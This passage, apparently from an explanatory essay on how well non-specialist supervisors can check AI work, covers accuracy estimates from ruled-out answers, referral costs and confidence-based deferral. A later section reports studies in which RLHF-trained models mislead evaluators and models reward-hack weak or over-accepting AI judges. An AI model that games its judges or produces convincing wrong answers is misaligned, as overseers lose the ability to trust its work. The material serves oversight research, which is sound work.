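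Let K be the number of options, A the AI's accuracy, and q the share of ruled-out answers that the AI avoided. When the AI is right, it always avoids the ruled-out answer, because that answer is wrong. When the AI is wrong, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, and a randomly chosen specialist will have ruled out that same option with probability 1/(K − 1). So the share of ruled-out answers that the AI picked is

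1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose specialists rule out one option on each of 300 four-option questions, and the AI avoids 276 of those options. Then q is 0.92, and the formula puts the AI's accuracy at 3 × 0.92 − 2, or 76%. Accuracy is lower than q because an AI that was always wrong would still avoid two thirds of the ruled-out options.

The estimate is also less precise than one from 300 ordinary labels, which give the right answer. Its standard error is the square root of (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, where n is the number of ruled-out answers. Here that is about 0.047, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 67% to 85%. About 83 ordinary labels would be just as precise. With four specialists, 300 "no" replies would come with about 100 "yes" replies, and using both would cut the standard error to about 0.032.

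Ruling out one option is less useful when there are many options. With 16 options and an AI that is right 22% of the time, it takes about 65 ruled-out answers to match one ordinary label.

An organiser who only wants to check one AI can do so more efficiently by asking the specialist whose field contains the AI's answer. If the specialists are reliable, each reply shows whether the AI was right, and 300 replies give a standard error of about 0.025. This method would also catch every mistake, whereas a "no" from a randomly chosen specialist exposes only one in three when there are four options. But choosing at random produces labels that don't depend on any AI's answers, so the organiser can reuse them to test the next model. It also hides the AI's answer from the specialists. A cardiologist who only received cases that the AI had attributed to the heart would soon work out what it had answered.

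### When specialists disown their own cases

The formula assumes that a "no" is always correct. Suppose instead that specialists wrongly answer "no" to one in five of the questions that belong to them. With four options, a quarter of the questions reach the right specialist, so 5% of all questions wrongly receive a "no". Another 75% correctly receive one. So 5 in every 80 "no" labels are false, or 6.25%.

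A false label rules out the right answer. If specialists make these mistakes independently of the AI's errors, the AI will have picked the ruled-out answer on 76% of the falsely labelled questions and avoided it on only 24%. Overall, q falls to 0.9375 × 0.92 + 0.0625 × 0.24, or 0.8775, and the estimated accuracy falls from 76% to about 63%. A small share of false labels lowers the estimate this much because the formula multiplies every change in q by three.

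However, the mistakes may not be independent. An unusual heart attack could fool both the cardiologist and the AI. The table shows the results if the AI is wrong on every case that the specialists say is outside their field. The AI's true accuracy is 76% in every row.

| Specialists' mistakes | Estimate from "no" replies | Estimate from "yes" replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| Disown one in five of their cases, independently of the AI's errors | 63% | 76% |
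| Disown one in five, always cases the AI also gets wrong | 77.5% | 95% |

In the last row, the specialists say "yes" only to the easier cases, so those cases make the AI look much better than it is. An organiser could notice that something was wrong, because specialists would claim 20% of the questions instead of the 25% they should. But in both of the lower rows the "yes" estimate is well above the "no" estimate, and the gap alone doesn't show which one to believe.

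Yin and colleagues did not test this problem in their experiments, because they generated the labels from benchmark answer keys instead of using real specialists. On medical exam questions, estimates of the AI's score from 300 ruled-out answers averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as its score on the full set. On the broader MMLU-Pro benchmark, the average was also close to the full score, but the standard deviation between runs was 12 points, compared with 2 for the same number of ordinary labels. Combining the two kinds of label usually gave steadier estimates than ordinary labels alone.

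The researchers also used the labels to guide programs that automatically design systems of AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, although for each benchmark the researchers reported the better of two versions of the signal. This suggests ruling answers out can help improve an AI as well as measure it, at least when the labels are correct.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap. They suggest using the method in debugging, where the engineers responsible for each part of a product could say whether a fault comes from their part. Debugging suits the method well, but engineers may be biased towards deciding that a fault belongs to another team.

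### When a referral is worth its cost

An organisation can also refer a case to a task expert. The invented adjacent expert in the earlier comparison of supervisors accepted 919 AI outputs, of which 55, or about 6%, were wrong. Suppose each error that gets through costs £5,000, and a task expert would catch 80% of them. Referring an accepted output then saves, on average,

55/919 × 0.80 × £5,000 ≈ £239

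If the task expert charges £200, the referral is just worth it. In general, it pays to refer if

share wrong × share the task expert would catch × cost of an error > fee

The 80% is the task expert's catch rate over all of the AI's errors. Using it here assumes that the errors the adjacent expert missed are no harder for the task expert to catch than the others. This independence assumption is probably too generous, because people with overlapping training tend to miss some of the same things. If the task expert caught only 60% of the remaining errors, the saving would fall to £180 and the referral would lose money. The referral breaks even at a catch rate of about 67%. An organisation can measure the real rate by giving task experts a set of errors that its adjacent experts have missed.

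The calculation also leaves out the correct work that the task expert would reject, which was 5% in the earlier example. If each wrong rejection cost more than about £840 to sort out, the referral would cost more than it saved.

With margins this thin, referring only the riskier kinds of work is better than referring all of it. Suppose two thirds of the accepted outputs are of kinds that are wrong 3% of the time, and the rest are wrong 12% of the time. At a fee of £200, referral pays only for kinds that are wrong more than 5% of the time. Referring only the riskier third gains £280 on each of those items, or about £93 per item averaged over all the accepted work. Referring everything gains about £40 per item. For the emergency physician, the riskier group might be X-rays where the software could have missed something small. A test with planted errors of each kind would provide the error rates.

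Referring work that the adjacent expert rejects is even more worthwhile. In the earlier example, they rejected 81 outputs and replaced them with their own answers, 51 of which were wrong. By the same arithmetic, referring the rejected outputs saves about £2,500 each. An adjacent expert who can reach a task expert should therefore usually refer rejected work instead of correcting it.

### When a second opinion changes nothing

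A referral is useful only if the answer could change what someone does. Suppose an emergency physician thinks a patient has a 60% chance of pneumonia and would give antibiotics for anything above 20%. If a radiologist's "no" would lower the chance to 25%, the physician would still treat. If antibiotics were risky for this patient and the physician would treat only above 40%, the radiologist's opinion could change the decision.

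In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) define the value of a second opinion as the average gain from changing the decision after hearing it. They estimated this value for five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, alongside an AI model. When a missed disease and a false alarm mattered equally, a radiologist's opinion tended to be most valuable on the X-rays where it improved the AI's prediction most. This held for all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition.

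When unnecessary treatment instead counted five times as heavily as a missed disease, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value on any X-ray in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the X-rays where the radiologist and the AI disagreed most, the opinion had no estimated value for 97%. The AI was rarely sure enough of disease to recommend treatment, and the radiologist's opinion rarely changed that. So strong disagreement isn't always a good reason to refer a case. The organisation also has to consider what it would do after each possible reply.

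### Why doubt is a poor trigger

The easiest rule is to let supervisors refer whatever they feel unsure about. This works only if they feel less sure about the errors than about the correct work. Suppose the adjacent expert refers the 20% of accepted outputs they doubt most. If their doubt is unrelated to whether an output is wrong, the task expert will receive about 11 of the 55 errors, the same as with random selection. The programmers who checked AI-written assertions were close to this case, since they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

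A supervisor's doubt is still worth acting on, but having no doubts is not a reason to skip a referral that the type of work calls for.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested related rules, which use the AI's confidence, the human's confidence or both to choose between their answers. The study compared answers from GPT-5-mini with those of more than 420 members of the public, on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception, among other things. On the test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and the people 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3%, but the study was far too small to show that the 0.4-point gain was real.

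People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between their answers and the AI's would have raised the score to 77.8%. The AI's confidence did not identify those questions well, because the AI was mostly unsure about questions that people also found hard. On the questions where it was least confident, the AI was right 37.7% of the time, while unaided people were right 28.4% of the time. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The study included no experts, who might have done much better on the specialised questions.

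Shi and colleagues had no more success, although their October study found more questions that people could correct. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the human or AI answers alone, whichever were better.

Their results suggest why. Researchers often measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance level is 50%. The figure was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence, 68% for Gemini's, and 64% for agreement among the human raters. Rescaling the confidence scores improved their calibration overall but did not necessarily make them better at separating right from wrong answers.

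Another option is to choose between the human's answer and the AI's by the content of the question. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues noticed that people were good at spotting familiar patterns of fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. Shi and colleagues had a language model use patterns like these to make the choice. This method kept more of the human corrections than one based on how consistently the AI answered, but it also overrode more correct AI answers. Sorting work by type therefore also requires measured error rates for each type.

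Referring low-confidence cases to experts has worked in some settings. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a system recommended epilepsy drugs and sent the half of cases it was less confident about to clinicians. In one group of patients, its recommendations for the other half matched the physicians' choices 95% of the time. However, agreement with a physician doesn't show that the drug was the best choice, and clinicians still had to handle half of the cases.

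*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested referral between AI judges. On one benchmark, a strong first judge that referred 10% of the items to a more expensive model scored 90.7%, compared with 91.7% for the expensive model alone. A weak first judge had to refer 80% to get within a point of the expensive model's score. If the same holds for people, referral by confidence will save more work for supervisors who are already good at the task than for weaker supervisors, who need it more.

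Whatever rule an organisation uses, it should also refer a random sample of the work that supervisors approved without hesitation. Otherwise it won't find out how often those approvals are wrong.

### When partial judgements train a model

Developers also use people's judgements to train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that people prefer or approve of. If the judges can't see certain errors, the model gets the same reward for answers with those errors as for correct answers.

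Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right, makes 30 errors that the supervisor recognises and makes 10 that the supervisor misses, so the supervisor approves 70 answers. If training removes the recognisable errors and leaves the ratio of correct answers to missed errors unchanged, the model will be right about 86% of the time and the supervisor will approve everything. The model has improved, but the share of its errors that the supervisor catches has fallen from 75% to zero, although the supervisor knows as much as before. If convincing errors are easier to produce than correct answers, the result is worse, because training can raise the approval rate without making the model more accurate.

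*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early experiment on this with models that are now very outdated. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training led evaluators to approve the models' work more often but barely made it more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. On the reading tasks, evaluators also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence.

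The faulty programs from after training often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those from before training usually failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the set-up caused much of this effect (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, presented at ICLR 2026). Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explains that the training code cut each story to roughly its first tenth, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The automated judge that rewarded it was never given the story. When the critics fixed one version of the reading task, accuracy rose along with the reward.

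They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. With those changes, the original pattern did not return even when they shortened the stories again, so the cuts alone can't explain the pattern. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they were less doubtful about the programming result. The original researchers replied that a judge without the story is a fair stand-in for people who have no time to read it. The critique is serious for ordinary RLHF, but a judge who can't see the relevant evidence is quite close to the case that matters here, a supervisor who rewards work they can't fully check.

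Later experiments with AI judges found similar effects. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions, using an AI checker to mark answers against a list of criteria. They measured the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected. With a weak checker, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger checker, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The checkers often credited answers that met only part of a criterion or were merely on the right topic, and an adjacent expert could easily make both mistakes.

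A better checker didn't solve the whole problem. Judges who used the list preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred its answers from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, and the list mostly rewarded completeness.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own judgements of its answers to school maths problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that discouraged reasoning. When the model could reason normally, it was right 84% of the time, and approval exceeded accuracy by only about nine points, since there were fewer wrong answers to make convincing.

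Adding more judges did not help much. Requiring approval from three models from different families still let through 55% of the wrong answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes another study in which nine AI judges from seven families were worth only about two independent votes. People who trained together may share blind spots too, so a hospital would probably gain more by adding a radiologist to a panel of emergency physicians than by adding another emergency physician.

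Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was given cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. But this judge could solve most of the problems itself. An adjacent expert who can answer only 60% of the questions, and approves only answers that match their own, would reject 40% of the correct answers.

Not every blind spot in a judge causes harm. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training reinforces an error only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it. Before training, only 19 of one model's 174,760 answers fitted any of 14 known patterns for exploiting a judge. The kind of mistake the judge makes also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models learned to exploit checkers that accepted answers too readily, while checkers that still ranked the answers correctly did no harm. AI judges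 often err towards accepting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that approvals of wrong answers made up at least 70% of their mistakes in 14 of 20 settings.

A model trained on mistaken rejections can also learn to repeat the mistakes. If the technology specialists at IG had trained a model on their edits, it might have learned to leave out the lines that invite readers to take the next step.

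None of these experiments compared adjacent experts with task experts as sources of training feedback. A cautious developer could still use adjacent experts for the judgements they have practised, and have task experts mark a sample kept out of training. If the adjacent experts' approval keeps rising while accuracy on that sample stays flat, the model is probably learning to satisfy them rather than to do the task better. The sample has to be marked by people who can see the errors, because markers who miss them would report the same false improvement.

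### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics and some kinds of software, a proof checker can do much of the judging. The AI writes its argument in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker confirms that every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to judge the steps, however long the proof is. A model trained against such a checker also gets no reward for an argument that merely looks convincing.

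Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. Suppose a hospital wants software that never recommends too much of a painkiller, and an AI proves in Lean that no recommended dose exceeds 4 grams. If 4 grams is the daily limit, the software could recommend that dose four times a day without contradicting the proof. A pharmacist would spot the problem in plain English but may not read Lean, while a programmer who reads Lean may not know that the limit is daily. Both are adjacent experts for this check, and they can do it together if the programmer translates the statement faithfully.

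Most of the work in the earlier examples has no such statement to prove, because no formal definition settles whether a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia.

A proof's assumptions may not hold in practice. Shah and colleagues used Lean to check their theorem about the value of a second opinion. The theorem assumes that the probabilities before and after the opinion are exactly right, but a hospital would have to estimate them. When the researchers distorted the estimates in one set of simulated cases, their method assigned a positive value to about half of the worthless second opinions. A hospital that relied on the theorem would therefore need someone who could tell whether its estimates were good enough.
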